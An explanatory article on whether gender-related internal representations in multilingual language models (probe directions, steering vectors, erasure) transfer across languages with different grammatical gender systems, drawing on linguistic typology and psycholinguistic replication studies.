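# Do value-relevant internal representations transfer across languages with different grammatical gender?

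## What does it mean for a value-relevant representation to transfer between languages?

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Most of today's large models learn from many languages. As a model processes a text, its internal states come to reflect properties of that text, such as whether the person in a story is a woman, whether people associate an occupation with men, or whether a request is harmful. Properties like these matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers try to read these internal states and sometimes to change them. A representation transfers between languages if a method for reading or changing it that was developed in one language also works in another.

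Gender is a hard test of transfer because languages differ widely in how much their grammar marks it. Spanish assigns every noun to a masculine or feminine class, including nouns for objects such as tables. English marks gender mainly in pronouns such as "he" and "she", and Finnish uses one pronoun for everyone. A model trained on all three learns about women and men from text that marks gender differently, so its representations of them may differ between languages.

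The question matters in practice because most safety work is done in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 publications and calls the field English-centric. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. If a representation of stereotypes or harm does not transfer, a developer who checks and corrects a model in English has learned little about how it behaves in Spanish or Hausa.

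### Reading and changing a model's internal states

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers take as input. In "The nurse smiled", the activation at "nurse" can carry information about the word itself, the words before it, and the sort of person the word usually describes.

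A *direction* is a line through the space of possible activations along which a concept varies. The simplest way to find one for gender is to average the activations for sentences about women, do the same for sentences about men, and subtract one average from the other. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) write this mean difference as Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages.

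A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·h. A researcher might train a probe on sentences labeled "about a woman" or "about a man", then test it on new sentences. If the test set has equal numbers of each, random guessing would average 50% accuracy.

*Erasure* removes an activation's component along a direction. If h is the activation and w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activation is h − (w·h)w. For example, if "nurse" scores 3 along a gender direction and "engineer" scores −2, both score 0 after erasure, and their components at right angles to that direction don't change.

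*Steering* instead adds a direction w to h, giving h + aw, where a sets the strength. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) added the mean difference between positive and negative words while models continued neutral openings such as "He turned on the computer". This made most of Gemma-3's continuations positive, and subtracting the same vector made them negative.

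A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that approximates an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large set, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ, where b is a constant, vᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is its strength, which is usually zero. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on two models and found features that a person can recognise, including one for plural nouns. They could make a model predict plural verbs in different languages by activating that feature alone.

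All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in activation space. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) splits it into three claims: simple probes can read concepts, moving activations along a direction changes the output, and activations are sums of such directions. Evidence that a probe can read a concept does not establish that moving activations along a direction will change the output.

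### Four notions of gender

Take a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, in which "her" refers to the doctor.

| Language | Sentence | Whose gender the speaker marks |
|---|---|---|
| English | The doctor asked the nurse to help her mother. | The doctor's, on "her" |
| Spanish | La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que ayudara a su madre. | The doctor's and the nurse's, on articles and nouns |
| Finnish | Lääkäri pyysi sairaanhoitajaa auttamaan hänen äitiään. | Neither |

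An English speaker can leave out the nurse's gender, but can leave out the doctor's only by using a device such as singular "their". A Spanish speaker has to specify both, although the possessive "su" fits a woman or a man. A Finnish speaker doesn't have to specify either, since "hänen" means "his" or "her". The linguist Roman Jakobson argued in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* that languages differ in what they oblige speakers to express, since any language can express the rest if a speaker wants to. His example was "I hired a worker", which a Russian cannot translate accurately without knowing whether the worker was a man or a woman.

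The sentence contains four separate things that people call gender. Cao and Daumé (2019) describe them for language technology researchers in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, and the same four appear in *Gender across languages*, by the linguists Hellinger and Bußmann.

*Grammatical gender* sorts nouns into classes that are "reflected in the behavior of associated words", a phrase that Kibort and Corbett's *Gender* quotes from an earlier linguist. The Spanish nouns "enfermera" (female nurse) and "mesa" (table) both take the article "la". Neither the English nor the Finnish sentence has grammatical gender.

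*Referential gender* is the gender of the person the text is about. The doctor here is a woman, which the English sentence shows with a pronoun and the Spanish sentence with "la doctora". The Finnish sentence does not indicate her gender.

*Lexical gender* is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", "madre" and "äiti". All three languages have it, and a word can have it without referring to an actual person. In Cao and Daumé's example, "Every son loves his parents", "son" refers to no particular person, but English still requires "his".

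*Social gender* is the stereotyped expectation that a nurse is a woman and a doctor is a man. It does not depend on grammar either. Tainio (2006), in *Gender in Finnish Language Use*, describes Finnish job titles ending in "-mies" ("man") that are supposed to cover everyone but that readers more often take to mean men. *Are Gender-Neutral Pronouns Really Neutral?* (2023) found a male bias even in the neutral pronouns of Finnish and Turkish.

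Machine translation can make errors when social gender and referential gender conflict. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) gives the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure" alongside a Spanish version that begins "El doctor le pidió a la enfermera". The Spanish makes the doctor a man, although "her" most naturally refers to the doctor. The translation follows social gender instead of referential gender, and the error is visible because Spanish grammar requires a choice between masculine and feminine. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) used a stereotype to counter this kind of error, writing "the pretty doctor" to push the translation towards a feminine form. It reports a case in which a stereotypically female adjective corrected the gender.

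### What counts as value-relevant

A direction that links "nurse" to women and "pilot" to men is value-relevant because someone might want to detect or weaken it. Directions for harmful requests, or for the social values that *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) studies in Chinese, are also value-relevant. The mechanism that puts "la" before "mesa" ("table") in Spanish is not value-relevant, because treating a table as feminine is not unfair to anyone and removing the mechanism would only make the model's Spanish ungrammatical.

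A model may store grammatical gender and the gender of the people described in the same place. Feminine articles and endings accompany women in most Spanish text, so Spanish sentences about women differ from sentences about men in both grammar and meaning, and the mean difference captures both. More generally, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that models pack many features into overlapping spaces, and that other factors that co-occur in the examples can contaminate the direction a researcher recovers. English has a similar problem with lexical and social gender. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) found the two badly entangled in English predictions, so that switching off the neurons behind "nurse/she" also damaged "woman/she".

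Suppose a model's activation consists of two numbers, the first tracking a person's gender and the second tracking feminine agreement. In English, changing a man to a woman changes the activation by (1, 0). In Spanish, the same change shifts it by (1, 5), because the articles and endings change too. "La mesa" ("the table") has a high second number and a zero for the first. A researcher who computes a "gender direction" from Spanish sentences therefore gets (1, 5), which is mostly grammar, and steering with it would alter how the model represents tables as well as nurses.

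### Three tests of transfer

The weakest test is *probe transfer*, in which a researcher trains a probe on one language and applies it, unchanged, to another. If a probe trained on English to detect a person's gender classifies Spanish sentences well above chance, some information about gender is readable in the same way in both languages.

Even this requires checking that the probe works in the language it was trained on. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect verb agreement in 17 languages and tested each on the other 16. Transfer was worse between languages with less similar syntax (a correlation of −0.66). But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing in their own languages, and all four languages are among the most distant in the sample. Without them the correlation weakened to −0.47. Dropping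 them also narrows the range of distances, which can itself weaken a correlation, so it is unclear how much of the original trend came from bad probes.

*Direction similarity* is a stricter criterion for transfer. A researcher finds a direction separately in each language and measures the angle between the two, normally with cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96.

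Cosine similarities between raw activations can mislead because activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones have high similarity. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs in six representative models. A similarity of 0.9 between an English and a Spanish activation may therefore be no higher than that of a random pair. Differences between mean activations are safer to compare, because the subtraction cancels any offset the two means share.

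The strongest test is *intervention transfer*, in which a change built in one language alters what the model does in another. Safety work needs this kind of transfer. *Same Values, Different Languages?* reports it in one setting, where value vectors from Chinese text raised the target scores in all five other languages tested. Laurent and colleagues found a much steeper drop across languages for sentiment. With a vector built from English words, Gemma-3 produced text with the intended sentiment and in the right language 95% of the time in English, 91% in German, 55% in Hausa and 26% in Sundanese.

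### Why passing one test does not imply passing the next

A probe can transfer between languages even when their directions differ. In the invented example, an English probe uses only the first number, which also separates women from men well in Spanish as long as it does not vary much for other reasons. The cosine between the two directions, (1, 0) and (1, 5), is only about 0.2. The example also suggests why a direction that can be used to read gender may fail to erase it. Deleting the English direction from the representations of Spanish text leaves the second number unchanged, so gender can still be read from that number.

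Something similar happens in real models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the English refusal direction (harmful prompts minus safe ones) with its counterparts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. For literal translations, the cosine was between −0.15 and 0.15 in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language; the exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46. Yet in two of the models, an English probe classified harmful Amharic prompts as unsafe with fairly high confidence in some settings. This is only suggestive, since confidence on harmful prompts is weaker evidence than the ability to distinguish them from harmless ones.

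Even when two languages represent a concept along similar directions, an intervention may not work in both, partly because a direction can predict a concept without having much effect on the output. A good probe gives more weight to activation values that vary little within each class, whether or not later layers use them. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from a probe adjusted for this variation to the plain mean difference, and steering worked best nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confined probes to the parts of the activation space where changes have large effects. Steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Two languages could therefore share a direction that classifies a concept accurately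 but has little effect when used for steering.

Scale is another reason steering can fail even when directions align, and cosine similarity does not measure it. In Gemma-3, Laurent and colleagues measured a steering vector about two and a half times as long as a typical Javanese activation, and applying it at full strength could make the output incoherent. In Llama-3.2, the sentiment directions of different languages were well aligned, yet steering succeeded less than 8% of the time in Javanese and Sundanese, against about 66% in English. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the model's small internal scale makes it hard to steer. The small model's weak command of Javanese probably also contributes, because a continuation in the wrong language counts as a failure.

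Conversely, a language can fail the probing test and still pass the steering test. Rahbar also steered the model in each language with directions from the other 16, and measured how much more strongly it then preferred the grammatical sentence. On average, directions from each of the 17 languages increased this preference more than random directions of the same size, including directions from the four languages whose own probes had failed.

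## How do languages differ in grammatical gender?

The two-number example above relied on the fact that Spanish texts about a woman usually contain feminine articles and endings. Danish nouns, by contrast, have two genders that have little to do with women and men, and Finnish has no grammatical gender. Researchers can use such languages to check whether a model confuses grammatical gender with the gender of people.

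### Gender shows in agreement

Linguists recognise grammatical gender by agreement, in which one word changes its form to match another. In the Russian for "The magazine lay on the table", the verb is "ležal". If a book lay there, the verb is "ležala", and if a letter lay there, it is "ležalo". Corbett uses these sentences in *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, to show that Russian has a gender system, since the verb changes only because the noun does.

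Linguists identify a noun's gender by how other words change to match it, rather than by the noun's own ending. The Russian noun "djadja" ("uncle") ends in -a, like many feminine nouns, but it is masculine because it takes the same verb form as the masculine noun for "magazine". Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has separate words for "boy" and "girl", but no other word changes to match them, so Corbett counts it as a language without gender.

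English is a borderline case. Its articles and adjectives don't change for gender, but Corbett treats the choice between "he", "she" and "it" as agreement and so counts English as a gender language, though an unusual one. Those pronouns mostly depend on the person or thing being discussed rather than on the noun's class, so English can still stand in for a language with almost no grammatical gender.

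The number of genders in a language depends on how they are counted. Corbett puts two nouns in the same gender if they take the same agreements in every context, singular and plural. Specialists in Bantu, the African language group that includes Swahili, traditionally numbered singulars and plurals separately, which gave around 20 "noun classes". Corbett's method gives a typical Bantu language seven to ten genders.

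By this standard, 145 of the 257 languages in the atlas's sample have no gender. Fifty have two genders, 26 have three, 12 have four and 24 have five or more.

### Sex is the usual basis, but not the only one

Every gender system has a core of nouns grouped by meaning. In *Sex-based and Non-sex-based Gender Systems*, Corbett reports that this grouping is based on sex in 84 of the 112 gender languages and on some form of animacy (whether something is human, or alive) in the other 28.

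Sex-based gender systems differ in how closely they follow sex. Tamil masculine nouns are almost exactly the nouns for men and male gods, and even "bull" and "cow" are neuter. Russian masculine nouns include the nouns for men, but also "magazine", "house" and "dolphin", while "shark" is feminine. If a model confused grammatical gender with a person's sex, the error would be hard to detect in Tamil, where the two nearly coincide. It could show up in Russian, which has thousands of masculine and feminine nouns for objects.

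In Maasina Fulfulde, a West African language, the words for "person" and "woman" share a gender with many other nouns for humans, while "elephant", "boat" and "tree" each belong to a different gender. Speakers use a separate word, not gender, to say that someone is a woman. Ojibwa, a North American language, has an animate gender that covers men, dogs and oaks, but also raspberries and kettles. Niger-Congo, the family that includes Fulfulde and Swahili, accounts for 17 of the 28 gender systems not based on sex.

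Agreement can also carry social judgements about people. In Lak, a language of the Caucasus, the word for "girl" belonged to a gender used mainly for animals and objects. Speakers began to use that gender's agreement to address young women politely, particularly those who earned their own living, and later extended it to any woman outside the family. The original feminine gender now has very few nouns, including "mother" and "grandmother".

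Sex-based gender looks less common in Grambank, a database of grammatical features with a larger sample. It lists 410 languages in which masculine or feminine matters for noun classes and 1,796 in which neither does, so under a fifth have sex-based gender, compared with about a third in Corbett's sample. Grambank appears not to count gender systems that show only in pronouns, as in English, but those are rare, so most of the difference probably comes from which languages were sampled.

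### Why the sun is masculine in French and feminine in German

Languages can give the same concept different genders. *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Schröter and Basirat, 2025) gives the example of "the sun", which is masculine in French ("le soleil") and feminine in German ("die Sonne"). Nothing about the sun explains the difference, but speakers still have to know which gender to use. Linguists call the rules that would let them work it out an assignment system.

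In *Systems of Gender Assignment*, Corbett finds that meaning alone determines the gender of all or most nouns in 53 of 112 gender languages. The other 59 use both meaning and the form of the noun, and no language uses form alone. Where linguists have studied the rules carefully, the rules predict the gender of at least 85% of nouns.

Kannada, spoken in southern India, assigns gender almost entirely by meaning. Nouns for men are masculine, nouns for women are feminine and nearly everything else is neuter, including dogs and infants. Qafar, spoken in Ethiopia and Djibouti, also uses sound. A noun that doesn't refer to a male or female being is feminine if it ends in an accented vowel, like "karmà" ("autumn"), and otherwise masculine, like "gilàl" ("winter"). "Abbà" ("father") is masculine even though it ends in an accented vowel, because meaning normally overrides sound.

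To work out a noun's gender, Russian speakers can rely on the pattern of endings it takes in different grammatical cases. Meaning would not help them much with objects. For example, "avtomobil´" and "mašina" both mean "car", but the first is masculine and the second is feminine.

A noun's form sometimes determines its grammatical gender even when the noun refers to a person. German "das Mädchen" ("the girl") is neuter because the diminutive ending "-chen" makes any noun neuter. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019) note in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* that a relative pronoun right after "Mädchen" is neuter ("das"), but the next sentence can begin with either "es" ("it") or "sie" ("she"). French "la personne" ("the person") is feminine whether it refers to a woman or a man. Gygax and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid such nouns when testing grammatical gender,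 since they are exceptions. They are useful for examining a language model for the same reason, because their grammatical gender does not depend on the person's gender.

A noun's grammatical gender can depend on both its meaning and its form. Schröter and Basirat describe earlier work in which Basirat and colleagues predicted the gender of Russian, French and German nouns from their spelling and from the contexts in which they appear. Spelling worked better, and adding context did not significantly improve the predictions. A model can therefore learn the gender of many objects from the spelling of their names, without using anything it has learned about women and men.

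Palmieri and Kogkalidis (2024), in *Nominal Class Assignment in Swahili*, tested how well meaning alone predicts a Swahili noun's class. They replaced each noun with its English dictionary definition, which removed all clues from form, and trained a small language model to guess the class. They measured its performance with F1, which combines how many of a class's nouns the model finds with how often its guesses for that class are right, and has a maximum of 100. The score was 89.4 for the class of people and animals, 60 for a class of mostly abstract nouns and 42 for the class that contains most plants. No other class scored much above 35. Translation into English loses some meaning, so these figures may understate what a Swahili speaker could predict. The ranking still fits linguists' earlier proposal that being alive is the clearest principle for assigning nouns to classes.

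### Five groups of languages

Gygax and colleagues built their index for psychologists who study how language affects people's ideas of women and men. They use a narrower definition than Corbett's, under which a language has grammatical gender only if its noun classes correlate considerably with sex. Their five groups differ in how often a speaker has to reveal a person's gender:

- In grammatical gender languages, such as French, Spanish, Czech and German, every noun has a gender, and nouns for people usually have a masculine and a feminine form. A French teacher is "l'enseignant" or "l'enseignante".
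- Languages that combine grammatical and natural gender, such as Norwegian and Dutch, also have genders for objects, but most nouns for people have one form for everyone. Pronouns usually show the person's gender.
- Natural gender languages, such as English, have no genders for objects and show a person's gender mainly in pronouns.
- Genderless languages with a few traces, such as Basque and Oriya, use the same pronouns for women and men, but have some gendered suffixes, adjectives or verb forms.
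- Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, leave gender out of pronouns and most nouns. Finnish still has a few pairs like "näyttelijä" ("actor") and "näyttelijätär" ("actress"), but speakers no longer form new ones.

Danish fits the description of the combined group. *Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?* (Horvath, Merkel and colleagues, 2016) uses an older scheme with only three groups, which puts Danish and Swedish with English. That makes sense for a study of job titles, because "doctor" has one form for men and women in each language. But it hides the grammatical gender that Danish has and English lacks, which is what makes Danish useful for a study of language models.

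The index covers 15 languages, most of them Indo-European, and bases its judgements about usage on native speakers' estimates. Usage also changes over time. French speakers are moving away from using the masculine "le ministre" to refer to a woman, after a 1997 government decision to feminise job titles. If a model's training data spans several decades of French, it will include both conventions.

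### The masculine generic

In many languages with masculine and feminine forms for people, the masculine can be used for men and also for mixed groups or people whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Spanish "los enfermeros" can mean a group of male nurses, but it is also the standard term for a group of ninety-nine female nurses and one male nurse. *Grammatical gender in Romance* describes the masculine as the default in Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, French, Italian and Sardinian, both for mixed groups and where there is no noun to agree with.

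Agreement spreads the masculine default through a sentence. In French, "chacun des lecteurs intéressés" ("each of the interested readers") has three masculine words, but the grammar allows the group to be all men or to include women. Experiments have found that people who see such phrases still often think of men.

Grammarians helped establish masculine forms as generic. According to Gygax and colleagues, French writers before the 17th century often named both sexes, as in "les auteurs et autrices", until grammarians promoted the masculine, arguing that men were nobler. English grammarians of the 19th century attacked singular "they" in favour of "he". German grammars began to describe masculine nouns as generic only in the 20th century. Gygax and colleagues know of no European language with a comparable bias towards the feminine.

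The masculine generic makes it harder to compute a gender direction from text. In Spanish, "las enfermeras" (nurses) refers to women, but "los enfermeros" can refer either to men or to a mixed group. If a researcher labels every Spanish sentence with masculine forms as "about men" and subtracts the average representations, the result contrasts women with a mixture of men, mixed groups and people in general. Using sentences about particular individuals whose gender is clear from the text avoids most of this problem.

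### Eight languages compared

| Language | Genders | Link to sex | What agrees | Pronouns for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Three, in pronouns only | Yes | Pronouns | he, she |
| Spanish | Two | For people; mostly arbitrary for objects | Articles, adjectives, pronouns | él, ella |
| German | Three | For people, with exceptions; mostly arbitrary for objects | Articles, adjectives, pronouns | er, sie |
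| Arabic | Two | For people; often arbitrary for objects | Verbs, adjectives, pronouns | huwa (he), hiya (she) |
| Danish | Two: common and neuter | Little or none | Articles, adjectives, the ending for "the" | han (he), hun (she), hen (neutral) |
| Swahili | Five or more | None; people and animals against the rest | Verbs, adjectives, demonstratives, possessives | yeye (he or she) |
| Finnish | None | None | Nothing | hän (he or she) |
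| Persian | None | None | Nothing | u (he or she) |

Pronouns need their own column because they don't always follow the rest of the grammar. In *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, Siewierska finds no gender in the pronouns of 254 out of 378 languages. Languages with gendered pronouns usually distinguish "he" from "she", but many Semitic languages, including Arabic, also have masculine and feminine forms of "you". A chatbot that addresses its user in Arabic may therefore have to pick a gender for that user, which English never requires.

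The atlas can mislead a researcher who selects languages by their pronouns. In *Persian / Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, Siewierska records a gender distinction in the third person singular. Persian uses "u" for both "he" and "she", so the distinction is presumably between pronouns for people and pronouns for things.

### Danish and Swahili: grammatical gender without women and men

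Corbett suggested that languages whose genders are not based on sex could act as a "control group" in research on language and gender. They can also be a control group in research on language models.

Danish once had masculine, feminine and neuter genders. According to Petersen's *Menneske*, its speakers used "han" ("he") and "hun" ("she") for things as well as people until about 1525. The masculine and feminine then merged into a common gender with its own pronoun, "den", and "han" and "hun" came to refer only to humans. In modern Danish, "en mand" ("a man"), "en kvinde" ("a woman"), "en læge" ("a doctor") and "en bil" ("a car") are all common gender, while "et hus" ("a house") and "et barn" ("a child") are neuter. Samtalegrammatik, a Danish grammar from Aarhus University, also distinguishes pronouns that follow the noun's gender ("den" and "det") from those that follow the person's ("han",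 "hun" and the gender-neutral "hen").

Danish text thus contains both kinds of information, in different words. Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, one for a person's gender and one for the noun's class. Replacing a man with a woman changes the activation by (1, 0), and replacing a car with a house changes it by (0, 1), so the cosine between the two changes is 0.

If a model represents a person's gender separately from Danish grammatical gender, steering it towards "woman" should change "han" (he) to "hun" (she) without affecting "en" and "et". Erasing the difference between common and neuter should impair its choice of articles and its choice between "den" and "det", but not its choice between "han" and "hun". If the model has merged the two, steering towards "woman" could also produce the ungrammatical "et læge" instead of "en læge" (a doctor), and a probe trained to distinguish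 women from men would partly separate cars ("en bil") from houses ("et hus"). Danish itself gives a model no reason to merge them, because neither of its grammatical genders corresponds to women or men. The confusion would have to come from another language, for instance if the model reused what it had learned about gender in Spanish or German.

Swahili takes the separation further, since its pronouns don't show a person's gender either. Contini-Morava's *Noun Classification in Swahili* gives the sentences "mtoto yule alianguka" ("that child fell") and "mfuko ule ulianguka" ("that bag fell"). Both nouns begin with "m-", but the words for "that" and "fell" change because a child is alive and a bag isn't. Nouns for people and animals take this animate agreement whatever their prefix. "Daktari alianguka" ("the doctor fell") is the same sentence for a woman and a man.

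Swahili verbs take the prefix "a-" for both a man and a woman, so a model that represents grammatical gender separately from people's gender should keep that prefix when a researcher steers it from "man" to "woman". A model that has merged the two might switch to a prefix meant for objects. The comparison has to be between women and men, because a large difference between nurses and bags would reflect the distinction Swahili grammar makes between people and things. Danish has a milder form of this problem, since most of its nouns for people are common gender.

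Researchers can also easily leave out Swahili by accident. Universal Dependencies' *NounClass*, a guideline page for a widely used collection of grammatically annotated text, gives Bantu noun classes a different label from "Gender", though it notes that the distinction is partly a matter of tradition. Searching that collection for nouns labelled with a gender will therefore find Danish but not Swahili. Schröter and Basirat took their nouns from that collection, and Danish is the only one of their seven languages without masculine and feminine genders.

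### Finnish and Persian: social gender without grammatical gender

Finnish and Persian have no articles or adjectives that agree with nouns in gender, but their speakers still have gender stereotypes about nurses and pilots. A model can learn these stereotypes from names, words like "mother" and what writers say about people in each job.

If a model represents social gender separately from grammatical gender, and in the same way in every language, then a direction that separates "nurse" from "pilot" in English should also separate "sairaanhoitaja" from "lentäjä" in Finnish. That direction should give no consistent score to "pöytä" ("table"), and erasing the model's representation of Spanish gender agreement should not change the stereotypes it shows in Finnish.

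If the model has merged the two, a gender direction from Spanish might work badly in Finnish because, as in the earlier two-number example, most of it is gender agreement, which Finnish lacks. Alternatively, gender could leak into Finnish nouns for objects, so that "pöytä" (table) scores as feminine because Spanish "mesa" and French "table" are feminine. The leak would be stronger evidence of merging, because nothing in Finnish grammar would explain it. Testing for it requires objects whose nouns have the same gender across the model's main languages. The sun would be a poor choice, because its noun is masculine in French and feminine in German.

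Persian, unlike Finnish, is related to Spanish and German, but it uses a different script from all three. If objects scored as feminine in both Finnish and Persian, shared spelling or family history would be an unlikely cause.

Poor transfer to these languages is harder to interpret. A model may separate grammatical gender from social gender in Spanish but represent social gender along a different direction in Finnish. A Spanish probe would then fail in Finnish even though the model hasn't merged the two kinds of gender. The model may also be weak in the language, which is a particular risk with Swahili. Training a probe within each language first would show whether the model represents social gender in that language at all.

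## Does a noun's gender change what people and models associate with it?

If a model treated Finnish "pöytä" ("table") as slightly feminine because Spanish "mesa" is grammatically feminine, grammar would be affecting how it represents the object. Psychologists have looked for the same effect in people for decades, for example by testing whether Spanish speakers think of tables as more feminine than English speakers do. This work is part of research on linguistic relativity, the hypothesis that the language people speak influences how they think.

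Language models learn from what people write, so if Spanish speakers described tables in more feminine terms, a model could learn that association from their adjectives. If they don't, a model that makes the association probably gets it from something else, such as the articles and endings that feminine nouns share with words for women.

### Keys and bridges

In the best-known experiment, from *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics* (2003), Boroditsky, Schmidt and Phillips chose 24 objects whose names have opposite genders in Spanish and German. Native speakers of each language, all highly proficient in English, wrote down the first three adjectives that came to mind for each object. The task was entirely in English, so participants saw no Spanish or German articles. English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study then rated each adjective as describing a masculine or feminine property.

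German and Spanish speakers both gave more masculine adjectives to objects with masculine names in their native language. For example, German "Schlüssel" ("key") is masculine, while Spanish "llave" is feminine. The German speakers' adjectives for keys included "hard" and "jagged", and the Spanish speakers' included "intricate" and "lovely". The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and German speakers' adjectives included "elegant" and "fragile", while Spanish speakers' included "strong" and "sturdy".

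The chapter does not give the number of participants, the size of the difference or a statistical test. It cites a manuscript "submitted for publication", but the full study never appeared. Readers therefore can't tell whether keys and bridges were typical of the 24 objects or just the clearest cases.

Culture could also explain such a result. Boroditsky and colleagues point out that fairy tales may personify objects according to their grammatical gender, and that German bridges might look different from Spanish ones. To rule this out, they taught English speakers part of an invented language, Gumbuzi, in which every noun is either "soupative" or "oosative". Pictures of women and girls belonged to one category, and pictures of men and boys to the other. They also divided 12 objects between the categories, and swapped the objects' categories for half of the participants. Participants called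 a violin delicate and curvy when it shared a category with the females, and noisy and piercing when it shared one with the males.

Culture cannot explain that difference, but the lesson made the link between category and sex obvious, and participants may have just applied the rule they had worked out. In another version, each category contained both males and females, and sharing a category no longer made two pictures seem more alike. This suggests that Danish common gender, which covers both women and men, should not make a car seem masculine or feminine.

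### Replications, and why the task matters

Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, tried twice to reproduce the adjective result, once with word associations and once with a primed lexical decision task, in which people see one word and then decide as fast as they can whether a second string of letters is a real word. If "key" brings masculine qualities to a German speaker's mind, a stereotypically masculine adjective should be easier to recognise right after it. They found no effect in either attempt, and concluded that the original result either came from an undocumented detail of the procedure or was a fluke.

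Other experiments did find effects. *Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity* (Samuel, Cole and Eacott, 2019) systematically reviewed 43 pieces of research with 5,895 participants. Some people took part in several conditions, so the review counts 7,334 "samples". Samuel and colleagues classed 32% of the samples as supporting an effect of grammatical gender on people's ideas of things, 24% as mixed and 43% as showing no support. Without one Italian study of more than a thousand participants, which found no effect, the shares are 38%, 28% and 34%.

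The results depended heavily on what participants had to do.

| Task | What participants do | Support | Mixed | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex assignment | Decide whether an object is male or female | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Voice choice | Pick a man's or a woman's voice for an object | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Similarity | Rate how alike an object and a person are | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| Name memory | Remember a human name given to an object | 36% | 31% | 33% |
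| Priming | Respond to a word after seeing another word or a picture | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| Two-key sorting | Press keys that also stand for "male" and "female" | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Property judgement | Describe or rate an object | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| Association | Link objects with males and females, for example by sorting pictures | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the support comes from tasks that ask people to assign a sex to an object or choose a voice for it. Without these tasks, support falls from 32% to 11% and the share of null results rises to 64%. A Spanish speaker choosing a voice for a table has no correct answer, and may fall back on "mesa" being feminine. That would show only that the speaker knows Spanish grammar. Describing an object, as in the keys and bridges experiment, gives people much less reason to think about grammar, and support almost disappears in tasks of this kind.

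These percentages are shares of verdicts, weighted by sample size, and do not measure effect size. A small effect could exist despite the null results. Some rows also include few samples, and the similarity row is based on three studies.

Samuel and colleagues suggest that the remaining effects could be learned associations between labels. An English speaker might find 3, 5 and 7 slightly stranger than 2, 4 and 6 because English calls them "odd". Similarly, a speaker of a gendered language might connect tables with women through the word "feminine" without thinking of tables any differently. This account fits well with the finding that support was 43% for speakers of languages with two genders and 16% for those with three, since gender follows a person's sex less closely in German, the most studied three-gender language, than in Spanish or French. But testing people in their gendered language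 did not increase support (29%, against 32% in a language without gender), which fits the account poorly.

A psychologist would be disappointed if a noun's gender affected only the words people associate with it and not their concept of the object. The distinction matters less for a language model, which learns everything it knows about tables from the words around "table". An association that changes the model's output is a problem whether or not it counts as a concept.

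Newer replications have mostly contradicted the hypothesis. Konishi (1993) found that German and Spanish speakers rated objects as more "potent" (powerful) when their names were masculine. Mahajan and Durgin (*A Conceptual Replication Of An Implicit Test Of Grammatical Gender Effects*, 2025) repeated the study with 240 bilingual speakers of German or Spanish, who gave their ratings in English, and then ran a closer replication in the native languages. They preregistered both studies, and their Bayesian tests, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, strongly favoured no effect in both.

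*Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception* (Flint and Ivanova, 2024) reports the recent result most favourable to an effect of grammatical gender. In the study, 432 people saw nouns for objects, each with one adjective associated with men and one associated with women, and chose the adjective that suited the noun better. The nouns had opposite genders in Spanish and German, and English speakers served as a control. Spanish speakers tended to choose adjectives that matched the noun's gender, but German speakers showed only a small, non-significant tendency in the same direction.

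The Spanish adjectives included "masculino" and "femenino", which are also the Spanish names for the two grammatical genders. Someone who had to choose between them for "llave" ("key") could have just named the noun's grammatical gender. The German list had "fraulich" and "männisch", which are not grammatical terms. The choice of adjectives could explain part of the difference between the languages, though Flint and Ivanova do not report results without them.

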